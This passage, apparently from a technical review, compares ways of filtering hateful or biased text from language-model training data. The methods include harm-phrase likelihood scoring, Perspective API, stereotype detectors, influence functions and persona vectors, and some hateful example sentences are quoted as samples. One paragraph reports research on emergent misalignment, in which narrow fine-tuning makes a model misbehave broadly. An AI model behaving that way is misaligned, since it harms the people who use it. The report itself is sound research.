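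A page that rebuts a hateful claim is therefore more likely to be filtered out, because it covers the same topic as the harm phrase and may quote similar words. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compared 1,826 harmful statements with replies written to counter them and found that the longest run of words a reply shared with the original averaged 3.4 words. One reply repeats the claim that "Jews are born greedy" to explain that it comes from medieval stereotypes. A likelihood score has no separate term for whether the writer endorses the quoted words. Human reviewers of Ngo and colleagues' filter found a larger share of expository text and counterspeech among the documents marked for removal than among the rest.

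This could especially damage fine-tuning data, where developers often include examples of a user making a racist request and the response declining it or explaining what is wrong with it. Such an example shares a harm phrase's topic and may share some of its wording, so the filter could delete text meant to teach a model how to respond.

### Correcting for each phrase's baseline

Some phrases are easier to predict than others, whatever document comes before them. A phrase's baseline, log p(t), is its log-probability with no document before it. Ngo and colleagues did not use this baseline, and the analysis of their method that follows is not their own.

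With only one harm phrase, subtracting the baseline doesn't change how the documents rank, because it shifts every score by the same amount. If the baseline is −4.1, a cut-off of −4.0 on the original scores removes the same documents as a cut-off of 0.1 on the differences.

The baseline does matter when several phrases share one cut-off. Suppose the phrase about jobs and immigrants has a baseline of −4.1, because it resembles many sentences in the news, and a cruder phrase about race has a baseline of −6.0. The table gives invented per-token scores for two documents.

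| | Jobs phrase | Race phrase | Highest score | Largest gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document (baseline) | −4.1 | −6.0 | | |
| News report on a factory closure | −3.8 | −5.9 | −3.8 | 0.3 |
| White supremacist blog post | −4.1 | −4.4 | −4.1 | 1.6 |

A cut-off of −4.0 removes the news report and keeps the blog post. The report only had to make an already predictable sentence slightly more predictable. The blog post made the race phrase about five times as probable per token (e¹·⁶ ≈ 5), but that phrase started so low that it still fell short. Subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking:

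gain(d) = maxₜ [ log p(t | d) − log p(t) ]

With a cut-off of 1.0 on the gain, the filter would remove the blog post and keep the report. The total gain for a phrase and a document, before dividing by length, is their pointwise mutual information, the same quantity that Yahia and colleagues calculated for pairs of words.

EleutherAI's note lists the correction among the standard ways to score multiple-choice answers. According to the note, GPT-3's developers used it on three benchmarks because it improved performance. The correction normally requires an extra model pass for every possible answer, but a harm-phrase filter uses the same phrases for every document, so four phrases need four extra passes in total. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) uses a related idea to find low-quality text, splitting each token's probability into how common the token is in general and how well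 it fits the text before it.

Measuring a phrase's baseline score with an empty context puts the phrase at the start of a text, which is an unusual position, and almost any document placed before it may change its score. A more realistic baseline is the phrase's average score over a random sample of the corpus, which the filter has already computed. Setting a separate cut-off for each phrase has the same effect as correcting for the baseline, as long as the cut-offs differ by as much as the baselines do.

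None of this separates a document's topic from its tone. An article that rebuts white supremacist claims would also show a large gain in the likelihood of the race phrase.

### Writing the phrases

A harm phrase should be a short, natural statement of the view to be removed. Besides the phrases about jobs and Antifa, Ngo and colleagues used "Black people are inferior to white people" and "Social justice warriors hate the white race", which they wrote as typical examples of modern white supremacist rhetoric.

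The four phrases target very different things. The sentence about inferiority states a racist belief outright. The one about Antifa criticises a political movement, and many people who hold no hateful views would agree with it. Filtering with the Antifa phrase removed pages including the mission statement of a conservative online community, which describes its members as informed, active patriots. Whoever chooses the phrases also decides what counts as bias and what counts as political disagreement. Ngo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use the method to remove opponents' speech from training data.

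They also found that phrases about politics were better at finding harmful text than phrases about sexism or homophobia, and none of the four published phrases concerns either of those subjects. They suggest that the corpus contained a disproportionate amount of news from 2011 to 2020, which exposed the scoring model to more political rhetoric. Another possible explanation is that sexist remarks appear in many kinds of text, from sports forums to workplace anecdotes, and so have less of the distinctive topic and tone that the score detects. The method has no demonstrated success with gender bias, so it would be a poor choice for a task like selecting the job advertisements in the previous section.

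The researchers also tried and failed to generate phrases automatically. They used "universal adversarial triggers", token strings constructed by a search procedure to make a model produce undesirable text. One search on their scoring model returned a garbled string that began "Psych ethical stereotype" and ended in four exclamation marks. Appending it to documents did not identify the harmful ones. Ngo and colleagues attribute this to the strings not resembling natural language. Part of the problem is probably also that the search finds strings that hateful text is likely to *follow*, while the filter needs sentences that are likely to follow hateful text.

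Today a developer could ask a language model for dozens of fluent candidate phrases, read the top-scoring documents for each, and discard the phrases that favor the wrong kind of document. It might also help to pair each harm phrase with an opposing sentence of similar length, such as "Black people are equal to white people", and score documents by the difference between the two scores. A shared topic should raise both scores, as it did for Liu and Chu's opposing statements, so the difference should depend more on the document's attitude. Both ideas still need testing.

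### Scoring models that are too small or too old

Ngo and colleagues tried to save computation by scoring documents with models of 128 million and 355 million parameters. These models did not reliably find text related to the harm phrases, so the researchers concluded that the method needs a larger model.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) cites evidence that a model much smaller than the one being trained can select training data by perplexity. That is easier than harm-phrase scoring because it only requires predicting how typical a document's own wording is. A harm-phrase score depends on the connection between a document and a sentence that may share none of its words. Model size could matter for this because, in Liu and Chu's experiments, smaller models responded more strongly to exact repetition, while larger ones responded more to related statements. A small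 scorer may therefore rely more on matching words, as a word list does.

The failed models date from 2021, and developers now train small models on far more text, so the lower limit may not stay at 355 million parameters. Liu and Chu found that the boost to *opposing* statements also grew with model size. A larger scorer should therefore be better at finding pages related to a harm phrase, but may be no better at telling racists from their critics.

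If the scoring model's training text ends before an event, the model can't reliably connect a phrase about the event with documents about it. Ngo and colleagues propose rerunning the filter with new phrases as new forms of hateful rhetoric emerge, but some of those phrases will also require a newer scoring model. They recommend recording the period that the scoring model's training text covers.

### The patent and the method's adoption

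Cohere received US patent 12,619,872 for the method on 5 May 2026. In *System and method for filtering datasets using conditional-likelihood filtration*, the inventors Ngo and Frosst (2026) claim the sequence from scoring and filtering a dataset to training a model on the result and using that model in an application. Claim 8 gives the score as p(t | d), with d taken from the beginning of a document. The patent's summary differs slightly in describing the removal of documents "shown to increase the likelihood" of the phrases, which is closer to the baseline-corrected gain. Claim 10 covers separate thresholds for different types of hate speech.

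Claim 2 covers a version in which the scoring model, already trained on the unfiltered data, is then fine-tuned on the filtered data. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers instead used the 1.5-billion-parameter model for scoring and fine-tuned a separate 355-million-parameter model, whose original training data had already been filtered with a blocklist.

Other developers do not appear to have adopted the method, based on published accounts of pretraining data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports and sorts the approaches to harmful content into eight categories, including word lists, blocked websites and toxicity classifiers. None of the eight is based on harm phrases. The survey can't rule out private use, since it lists ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, whose reports did not mention any such filter.

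### Asking the model a yes-or-no question

A more direct way to use a language model's knowledge is to ask it whether a document contains the unwanted content. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, did this shortly before Ngo and colleagues published their filter. They put a text in quotation marks, added a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and compared the probabilities of the next word being "Yes" or "No":

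score = p(Yes) / [ p(Yes) + p(No) ]

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, the score is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. Both answers are single words and every document gets the same question, so the score avoids comparing phrases of different lengths. A developer also only has to describe what to look for, rather than write an example of each hateful view.

Schick and colleagues tested the question on sentences generated by GPT-2, using Perspective API's ratings as the standard. They used 20,000 sentences for each of six kinds of harmful language, half with the highest ratings and half with the lowest. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance. Average accuracy was 72.7 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 87.3 percent for an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. The test was easier than classifying a real corpus because it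 left out sentences with middling ratings. Even a small change to the format, dropping the words "Question:" and "Answer:", severely reduced accuracy for almost every model.

*Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language* (2021) used the same formula to detect social bias in documents, with a cut-off of 0.5. The best-known use in data selection is Ask-LLM, which Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues introduced in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (2024). Ask-LLM asks an instruction-tuned model whether a document would be useful for pretraining. The prompt specifies that a useful document is well formatted, contains some knowledge of the world and has no harmful, racist or sexist content. The score is the probability of "yes", and the developer keeps the highest-scoring documents.

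In the Ask-LLM pretraining experiments on C4, models trained on the selected documents outperformed models trained on the full dataset, even when the filter rejected 90 percent of the data. A scorer with only 60 million parameters still beat most of the other selection methods tested. But Ask-LLM gives one score for formatting, knowledge and harm together, so the small scorer may have done well just by rejecting spam and broken pages, and its result doesn't show that it can recognise racism. A well-written and informative document with a racist argument might also get a good score, so a prompt used to filter for bias should ask only about bias.

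Ask-LLM has had more influence than harm-phrase scoring. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, lists Ask-LLM among the main model-based methods for selecting pretraining documents. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) adapts Ask-LLM to task-specific training data. The adapted version checks whether an example is suitable for training, say, a translation model, and the absence of harmful content is again one condition among several.

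A direct question can at least ask a model to distinguish between stating a hateful view and reporting one, though models sometimes get it wrong. Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether texts used hateful language or merely mentioned it, and it misclassified 20 percent of the counterspeech as use. When they asked whether a text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged about 9 percent of the counterspeech and missed 20 percent of the hateful statements. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may well do better.

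## Scoring with classifiers, model judges and influence estimates

When a model judge is asked whether a document is hateful, its yes-or-no answer depends on what it learned about hateful language in its own training. A classifier learns to tell hateful text from other text using examples that people have labelled. Influence methods estimate how training on a document would affect the model being fine-tuned, instead of judging the document's content.

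### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, people label a collection of texts as toxic or not, and a model learns to predict the labels. The model then scores each new document between 0 and 1, and the developer removes documents above a cut-off. Labelling takes a lot of human work, but the model can be small, so scoring needs little compute.

The most widely used toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it, 29 of which used it to filter training text. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.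 Jigsaw trained it on 38 million records in 18 languages, mainly forum comments. It is free and responds in about a tenth of a second, so scoring 10,000 short examples one after another would take about 17 minutes.

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Annotators of the training data could label a comment toxic if it met either half of that definition, so the main score covers swearing and bad manners as well as prejudice. A separate "identity attack" score comes closer to measuring bias against social groups.

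A document with a Perspective score of 0.7 usually has far less than a 70 percent chance of being toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, and the share in most corpora is far lower. Suppose the score is a correct probability for that balanced dataset, but only 1 percent of a developer's documents are toxic. A score of 0.7 implies odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying these by the true starting odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of about 0.024, which is a probability of about 2.3 percent. On the same assumptions, a score of 0.99 gives a 50 percent chance.

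The service also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation omits. That is roughly 85 words, or about a quarter of a typical C4 page. Splitting a document into pieces and keeping the highest score avoids the limit, but it makes long documents more likely to be wrongly removed, as a blocklist does.

### Errors on dialect and identity terms

In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Later studies found that it disproportionately flags African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. It also labels counterspeech as hateful and misses hostility that depends on background knowledge. Its performance also varies by language. One abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English.

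Hartmann and colleagues point out that a filter with these errors removes text by and about some minorities at a higher rate, so the resulting model may understand those communities less well. Outsiders cannot trace the cause of these errors because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data or what instructions they followed.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent. The same cut-off could therefore remove a very different set of documents from one year to the next.

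Using Perspective both to filter the data and to grade the model hides these errors. Borchers and colleagues' word-list score had the same weakness. Ngo and colleagues avoided it by filtering with harm phrases and grading with Perspective.

### The closure of Perspective and its replacements

Perspective is no longer a sensible choice for a new filter because it will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access in February and will not help users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare a replacement with it, but nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective after it closes.

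The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, which anyone can download and keep at a fixed version. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it largely shares Perspective's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories, but the model behind it can change without notice, as Perspective's did.

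Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open "guard" models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe content. They take a written policy in the prompt, so a developer can change the definition of harm without labelling new data. The filter's quality then depends heavily on that policy, and developers need to record each version.

### A two-step stereotype detector

Classifiers for toxic language aren't designed to find a politely worded stereotype. Görge and colleagues built a detector for stereotypes out of two general-purpose language models. It works on single sentences and checks only those that contain a word from their lists of group labels:

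1. **Flag.** Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, answers six questions about the sentence. They include whether it names a social group, whether it expresses a belief about the group or a fact, and whether the information concerns the group's behaviour or traits. The last question is whether the sentence contains a stereotype. This step should miss as few stereotypes as possible, even if it raises many false alarms.
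2. **Mark.** Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, fills in a form about each flagged sentence. It records, for example, whether the sentence is about a whole group or one person, whether it describes a lasting trait or a single event, and whether the description is negative.
3. **Score.** A linear regression, which is a weighted sum of the answers, turns the form into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the weights to 142 sentences from CrowS-Pairs that people had already rated for the strength of the stereotype.

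The researchers' prompt includes the sentence "Young women are usually too emotional to make a decision!" Sociolinguists associate strong stereotypes with negative claims, lasting traits and whole groups, and this sentence has all three. By contrast, "The girl helped her mother yesterday" describes one person on one occasion. The larger model doesn't have to judge how offensive a sentence is, which limits the effect of its own biases, and a person can check which answers produced a high score.

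The two-step design also saves computation. In Small Heap, 555,767 sentences mentioned a gender, age or religious group. The small model flagged 36,681 of them, and the detector classed 15,645 as strong enough stereotypes to remove. If computation rises in proportion to model size and the prompts are of similar length, the two steps together take about a sixth of the computation needed to run the 70-billion-parameter model on every sentence. That is still far more computation than a small classifier needs.

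### Accuracy on constructed and real sentences

The researchers tested the detector on 237 sentences from StereoSet, a benchmark of short sentences written by crowdworkers, and on 134 real sentences from Small Heap, 31 of which they labelled as stereotyping. They compared it on the same sentences with Perspective's identity-attack score, Llama Guard 3 8B, and ALBERT-v2, a small classifier whose training data included StereoSet. The last two columns below are approximate counts, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

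| Method | Accuracy, StereoSet | Accuracy, real text | Stereotypes found (of 31) | Other sentences flagged (of 103) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 93.1% | 79.9% | 18 | 14 |
| Flagging step only | 93.4% | 68.7% | 27 | 38 |
| ALBERT-v2 | 93.4% | 58.2% | 24 | 49 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 83.7% | 67.2% | 25 | 38 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.5% | 68.7% | 8 | 19 |
| Always answering "no stereotype" | n/a | 76.9% | 0 | 0 |

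Every tool did worse on real text, and ALBERT-v2's score fell by 35 percentage points. StereoSet results are therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will work on a training corpus. Accuracy is also misleading when most sentences are harmless. A rule that never flagged anything would have scored 76.9 percent on the real sentences, better than every method except the full detector.

Adding the second step cut the false alarms from about 38 to 14, but it also lost about 9 of the 27 stereotypes that the first step had found. Some of the apparent false alarms could be worth removing, because 25 of the 103 other sentences contained another kind of harmful language. This caveat matters most for Perspective and Llama Guard, whose developers built them to find abuse rather than stereotypes.

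The sample was small and deliberately difficult. The researchers ran four models on 10,000 random sentences, then picked similar numbers of sentences in which none, one, two or three of the models detected a stereotype, and a smaller number in which all four did. Ordinary text contains many more easy cases. However, the results for Perspective and the full detector use the cut-offs that worked best on these same sentences, which probably inflates both sets of results. In a separate check on 150 sentences about age that the first step had flagged, average precision was 62 percent and average recall 64.5 percent, again at the best cut-off.

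The detector wrongly gave a score of 0.72 to "he's a muslim somali immigrant", which states only facts about one man. It gave 0.99 to a sentence reporting that a woman had called a group "racist, sexist, homophobic". The researchers told their human raters to count a quoted stereotype as a stereotype, because quoting it can spread it. By that standard, removing counterspeech that quotes a stereotype counts as a success, so a developer who wants to keep it would have to change both the prompt and the test.

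The two language models in the detector date from 2024, and replacing them with newer ones might reduce such errors. A developer needs a new word list and some new examples to cover another social group. Covering another kind of harm, such as threats, would require a different form and new human ratings, because the current form's questions describe how people express stereotypes.

### Influence functions

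Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Someone filtering data can use them to estimate how removing each example would change the model, instead of retraining it once per example.

A developer first chooses a measure M of the model's behaviour, such as its probability of writing a toxic sentence. The influence of an example x on that measure is:

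influence(x) = −∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and the loss L(x, θ) measures how badly the model predicts x. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradient ∇M shows which parameter changes would increase the chosen measure M. The Hessian H describes how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves in each direction, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits a change in the parameters. A positive result means that giving x more weight would increase M. If M measures something harmful, the examples with the highest influence are the ones to remove.

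Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, applied this idea to classifiers that make decisions about people. They mainly measured the difference between two groups in how often the classifier gave a favourable prediction. They identified the 500 training examples that most increased this gap and adjusted the parameters to approximate a model trained without them. On three datasets the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.01, from 0.22 to 0.01, and from 0.17 to 0.03. The third dataset, CivilComments, consists of online comments, but the task was still classification, whereas a language model that writes free text has no single prediction to equalise.

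### Influence scores for toxic text

In *IF-GUIDE* (NeurIPS 2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues began by using influence functions as a plain filter on a language model's training text. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, removed the documents with the most influence on toxic output, and trained it again. Removing up to 10 percent of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half lowered it by 33 percent but raised perplexity by 21 percent. Removing documents that Detoxify flagged lowered the same model's toxicity by 39 percent with almost no change in perplexity.

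The plain method failed partly because influential documents often contained common, harmless tokens such as punctuation and "the". One score per document also gives too little weight to a toxic sentence in a long page. The researchers' improved method works as follows:

1. **Collect examples of the behaviour.** They used about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 harmless continuations from RealToxicityPrompts, which Detoxify had sorted. A balanced set of 10,000 worked almost as well.
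2. **Compute the difference.** They averaged the gradients for the toxic examples and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. This largely cancels the influence of tokens that help with both.
3. **Score each token.** They calculated the influence of every token in the training text on this difference.
4. **Select tokens.** Starting with the documents that had the most high-scoring tokens, they selected tokens in the top 1 percent and one neighbour on each side, up to 2 percent of the corpus.
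5. **Penalise the tokens.** The selected tokens stayed in the text, but training lowered the probability that the model gave them.

Filtering only stops a model from learning a passage, but the last step also penalises the selected tokens. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another model that ignored these tokens without penalising them. The table shows results for Pythia-410M trained from scratch. Maximum toxicity is the highest Detoxify rating among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.

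| Treatment of the training text | Maximum toxicity | Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | baseline | 20.80 |
| Blocklist | 0.437 | −23% | 20.61 |
| Detoxify filter | 0.356 | −38% | 20.60 |
| Influence scores, tokens ignored | 0.301 | −47% | 20.78 |
| Influence scores, tokens penalised | 0.135 | −76% | 21.88 |

This is a rare direct comparison of a word list, a classifier and influence scores. Influence scores selected training text better than the classifier, but most of their advantage came from the penalty. The comparison is also not size-matched. The word list and classifier filters replaced whole examples with clean text, while the influence method selected individual tokens.

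The researchers used Detoxify to choose the toxic examples, run one of the filters and rate the outputs, so the results could partly reflect its errors. They therefore rated the outputs again with a classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes and veiled insults. On that measure, the blocklist lowered the same model's maximum toxicity by 19 percent, the Detoxify filter by 28 percent and the penalty by 53 percent. The methods ranked in the same order as under Detoxify's ratings, but the reductions were smaller. The researchers did not report this second rating for the model that only ignored the tokens.

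Coalson and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, by which they mean any further training, on up to 800 million tokens of web text. Across six models of up to 12 billion parameters, maximum toxicity fell to about a third of its original level in the weakest result and less than a fifth in the strongest, while perplexity rose by at most 6.5 percent. All of these models used the penalty, so the experiment does not show what removing the same tokens before fine-tuning would achieve.

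### The cost of influence scores

Influence scores take a lot of computation because they need gradients as well as predictions. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model would take 145 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. Faster calculations and a scoring model with 160 million parameters cut this to 7.5 hours. At these rates, a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with 500 tokens each would take between 2 and 44 minutes, plus a one-off calculation to approximate the Hessian. Computing time is therefore a serious obstacle for a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens but not for most fine-tuning sets.

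The small scoring models worked about as well as the large ones, unlike in harm-phrase scoring. Pairs of them agreed on only about 45 percent of the selected tokens on average. Many different selections seem to reduce toxicity, so a high influence score is weak evidence that a passage is harmful. Some documents scored highly just because they repeated one token many times.

The method could in principle target social bias directly. A developer could replace the toxic and harmless examples with pairs of stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences, as in CrowS-Pairs, and look for training text that favours the stereotyped versions. This might even detect implicit stereotypes, such as the link between "nurse" and "she". The approach seems to be untested, and evaluating the result would require a different benchmark.

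### Screening by internal activations

A cheaper way to predict an example's effect uses the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors" for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as hostility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to obtain one automatically from a written description of the trait. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to suppress it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

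v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

To screen a fine-tuning example, a developer compares the activations for the answer in the dataset with those for the answer that the model would have written itself:

score = [ a(dataset answer) − a(model's own answer) ] · v / |v|

A high score means that the example would pull the model towards the trait. A hostile answer can still score near zero if the model already writes that way, because the score measures change. According to the textbook, this comparison can flag harmful examples that ordinary model-based content filters miss.

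*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews evidence that these directions help cause a model's behaviour. In "emergent misalignment", fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, and persona vectors predicted the resulting shifts in personality. Adding the vector to a model's activations produced the misaligned behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour. Coalson and colleagues found a similar direction for toxicity by comparing activations on 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless prompts. Shifting a 1-billion-parameter model's activations along this direction, from strongly negative to strongly positive, raised toxicity from 0.47 to 0.69.

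Given these results, activation screening could plausibly detect hostile language, but no published test seems to have measured how well it selects fine-tuning data to reduce social bias. A vector for "prejudice" might also capture rudeness or informality, since the contrasting answers can differ in several ways. Reading the highest-scoring examples would be the first way to check for this.

### Comparing the scoring methods

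No one appears to have compared harm-phrase scoring directly with any of these newer methods, so the table compares what each method requires and which text it takes into account, not how accurate it is.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Computation | Context behind the score | Changing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist or word-list frequency | A word list | Negligible | None; single words only | Edit the list |
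| Harm-phrase likelihood | A few sentences and a scoring model trained on unfiltered text | One short model pass per document and phrase | Opening of the document (up to 384 tokens with the phrase), without separating support from criticism | Write new phrases and check what they remove |
| Yes-or-no question | A question and a capable model | One model pass per document | As much text as fits in the prompt | Rewrite the question |
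| Trained classifier | Nothing for an existing one; many labelled texts for a new one | One pass through a small model | One passage; 501 characters for Perspective | Label new data and retrain, or rewrite the policy for a guard model |
| Two-step stereotype detector | Group labels, prompts with examples, and human ratings | A 7-billion-parameter model for relevant sentences and a 70-billion-parameter model for flagged ones | The sentence, plus the one before it in the flagging step | Easy for a new group; hard for a new kind of harm |
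| Influence scores | Thousands of examples of wanted and unwanted output | 7.5 to 145 hours on one H100 per billion tokens | Each token together with the text before it | Replace the examples and score again |
| Persona vectors | A description of the trait and access to the model's activations | A new answer from the model for each example, plus passes to record activations | The whole prompt and answer | Write a new description and extract a new vector |

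## Setting the cut-off and reading what would be removed

All the scoring methods rank documents, but the developer still has to choose a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off removes more harmful documents but also more harmless ones. The developer can't tell from the scores alone how many documents of each kind fall on either side, so people have to read and label a sample.

### What eleven readers found

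Ngo and colleagues asked eleven employees of their company to label documents from their pretraining corpus. "Harmful" documents contained identity-based hate speech, propaganda or misinformation. An encyclopedia entry on the history of racism in North America would be expository text, and an educational website criticising racist practices would be counterspeech. "Unknown" documents were unreadable or not in English.

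| Label | Proposed for removal | Proposed to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Expository or counterspeech | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unknown | 1.55% | 5.88% |

Harmful documents were 14 times as common in the removal group as in the comparison group, so the score does help identify them. But precision was only 9.43 percent, which means more than 90 percent of the documents in the removal group were harmless.

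Recall depends on how many documents the filter removes and how many it keeps. The cut-off of −4.0 made the corpus 3.7 percent smaller. If that is also the share of documents removed, and the labelled group consisted of those documents, the filter removes 37,000 documents out of every million. About 3,500 of them are harmful (9.43 percent), as are about 6,400 of the 963,000 it keeps (0.66 percent). Recall is therefore 3,500 / (3,500 + 6,400), or about 35 percent.

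The paper leaves open whether this is the right reading. When discussing the labels, the researchers refer to documents in the "top 10% of likelihoods", but they don't say which group the labellers sampled. If the labelled group was the top 10 percent, the percentages describe a much larger removal:

| Per million documents | Top 3.7% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, removed | 3,500 | 9,400 |
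| Harmful, kept | 6,400 | 5,900 |
| Expository or counterspeech, removed | 2,200 | 5,900 |
| Harmless, removed | 30,800 | 83,200 |
| Precision | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Recall | 35% | 61% |

The staff may also have labelled the top 10 percent even though the final cut-off removed only 3.7 percent. In that case neither column applies to the actual filter. Its precision would probably be above 9.4 percent, since the highest-scoring documents should be the most harmful. Its recall would lie between 23 percent, if harmful documents were spread evenly through the top 10 percent, and 61 percent, if they all scored above the cut-off.

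Ngo and colleagues don't report how many documents the staff read, so none of these figures has a margin of error. They also don't say whether more than one person labelled each document, or whether the labellers knew which group it came from.

### Why most of the removed documents were harmless

Low precision is normal when harmful text is rare. On the 3.7 percent reading, about 1 percent of the corpus was harmful. The filter removed 35 percent of the harmful documents and only 3.4 percent of the others, but the others were about 100 times as numerous. In general, if h is the share of documents that are harmful, r is recall and f is the share of other documents that the filter wrongly removes:

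precision = r·h / [ r·h + f·(1 − h) ]

The filter's precision also depends on how common harmful examples are in the dataset. With the same r and f, precision would be 72 percent on a collection of forum posts of which 20 percent were harmful, but about 1 percent on a carefully written instruction set with one harmful example per thousand. A precision figure from a pretraining corpus is therefore little help in predicting how a filter will perform on a fine-tuning set.

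The filter also wrongly removed some kinds of text more often than others. On the 3.7 percent reading, it removed 22 percent of all expository text and counterspeech but only 3.3 percent of harmless documents. One would expect this if the score responds to a document's topic as well as its attitude.

Ngo and colleagues also compared their filter with Perspective API, which gave most of the documents they removed a toxicity rating below 0.5. They present this as a sign that the two methods capture different text. Given the labels, much of the difference is probably harmless text that neither method should remove.

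Görge and colleagues' stereotype detector seems far more precise, with 62 percent precision and 64.5 percent recall on sentences about age at its best cut-off (0.63). But the detector's first step had already flagged all of those sentences, so stereotypes were much more common among them than in ordinary text. The recall figure also leaves out any stereotype that the first step missed.

Both percentages also appear to be averages over two classes, stereotypes and other sentences. Such an average can hide poor precision on the sentences a filter removes. In the same researchers' test on real sentences, the published precision was 71.3 percent, but only about 56 percent of the sentences the detector flagged were stereotypes. The 62 percent may also overstate the precision on flagged sentences. Görge and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false alarms but consider it acceptable for now, because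 removing too many sentences shouldn't prevent them from reducing bias.

### The pages removed for "Antifa is anti-American"

Ngo and colleagues list twelve pages removed by this harm phrase. The pages give some idea of what kind of harmless text a filter removes, which percentages don't show. The researchers don't say how they chose the twelve, so these may not be typical, and all of them scored close to the cut-off.

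Six of the excerpts express right-leaning views on American politics. One is the conservative community's mission statement, and another criticizes a liberal state representative for caring more about filing a joint tax return than about unemployment. The excerpt with the highest score of the twelve comes from a page selling a T-shirt and complains that the Democrats have failed America.

The other six have less in common. They include the criticism of religious morality, the newspaper's comment rules, a news report on Donald Trump's complaints about German cars, a viewer's angry reaction to a documentary about a musician, and a column playing down a flu outbreak.

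None of the excerpts is hate speech against a social group, though a few might meet the labellers' broader definition of harm. One of these is a November 2020 post by Trump claiming that he easily won the presidential election on legal votes, which is misinformation. But the filter can't check claims about votes, so it probably removed the post because of its subject and tone.

The religious example and the comment rules look like random errors, which remove some useful text but don't bias the corpus in any particular direction. The six political pages are a more serious problem because they share a political leaning. A filter that repeatedly makes this kind of error changes the balance of opinion in the training text, even if its developer only wanted to remove hatred.

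### How removing opinions could change a model

Right-leaning text is already scarce in some training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples from six open datasets and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six. In the main pretraining dataset for Olmo 3, 3.84 percent of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.17 percent leaned right. The gap was proportionally much wider in the model's supervised fine-tuning data, at 2.27 and 0.36 percent.

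Ngo and colleagues' filter removed 3.7 percent of their corpus, which is more than the share of right-leaning documents in any of these datasets. A filter that removes that much could in principle remove every right-leaning document. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with the same composition as Olmo 3's would contain about 36 right-leaning examples, so a few dozen mistaken removals could eliminate one side of an argument.

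Ceron and colleagues also compared positions in the training data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88. This doesn't prove causation, but an earlier experiment supports a causal link. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), researchers continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan text. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right, although most of the shifts were small. Removing a few political pages before fine-tuning would probably have a smaller effect than training on a whole partisan corpus.

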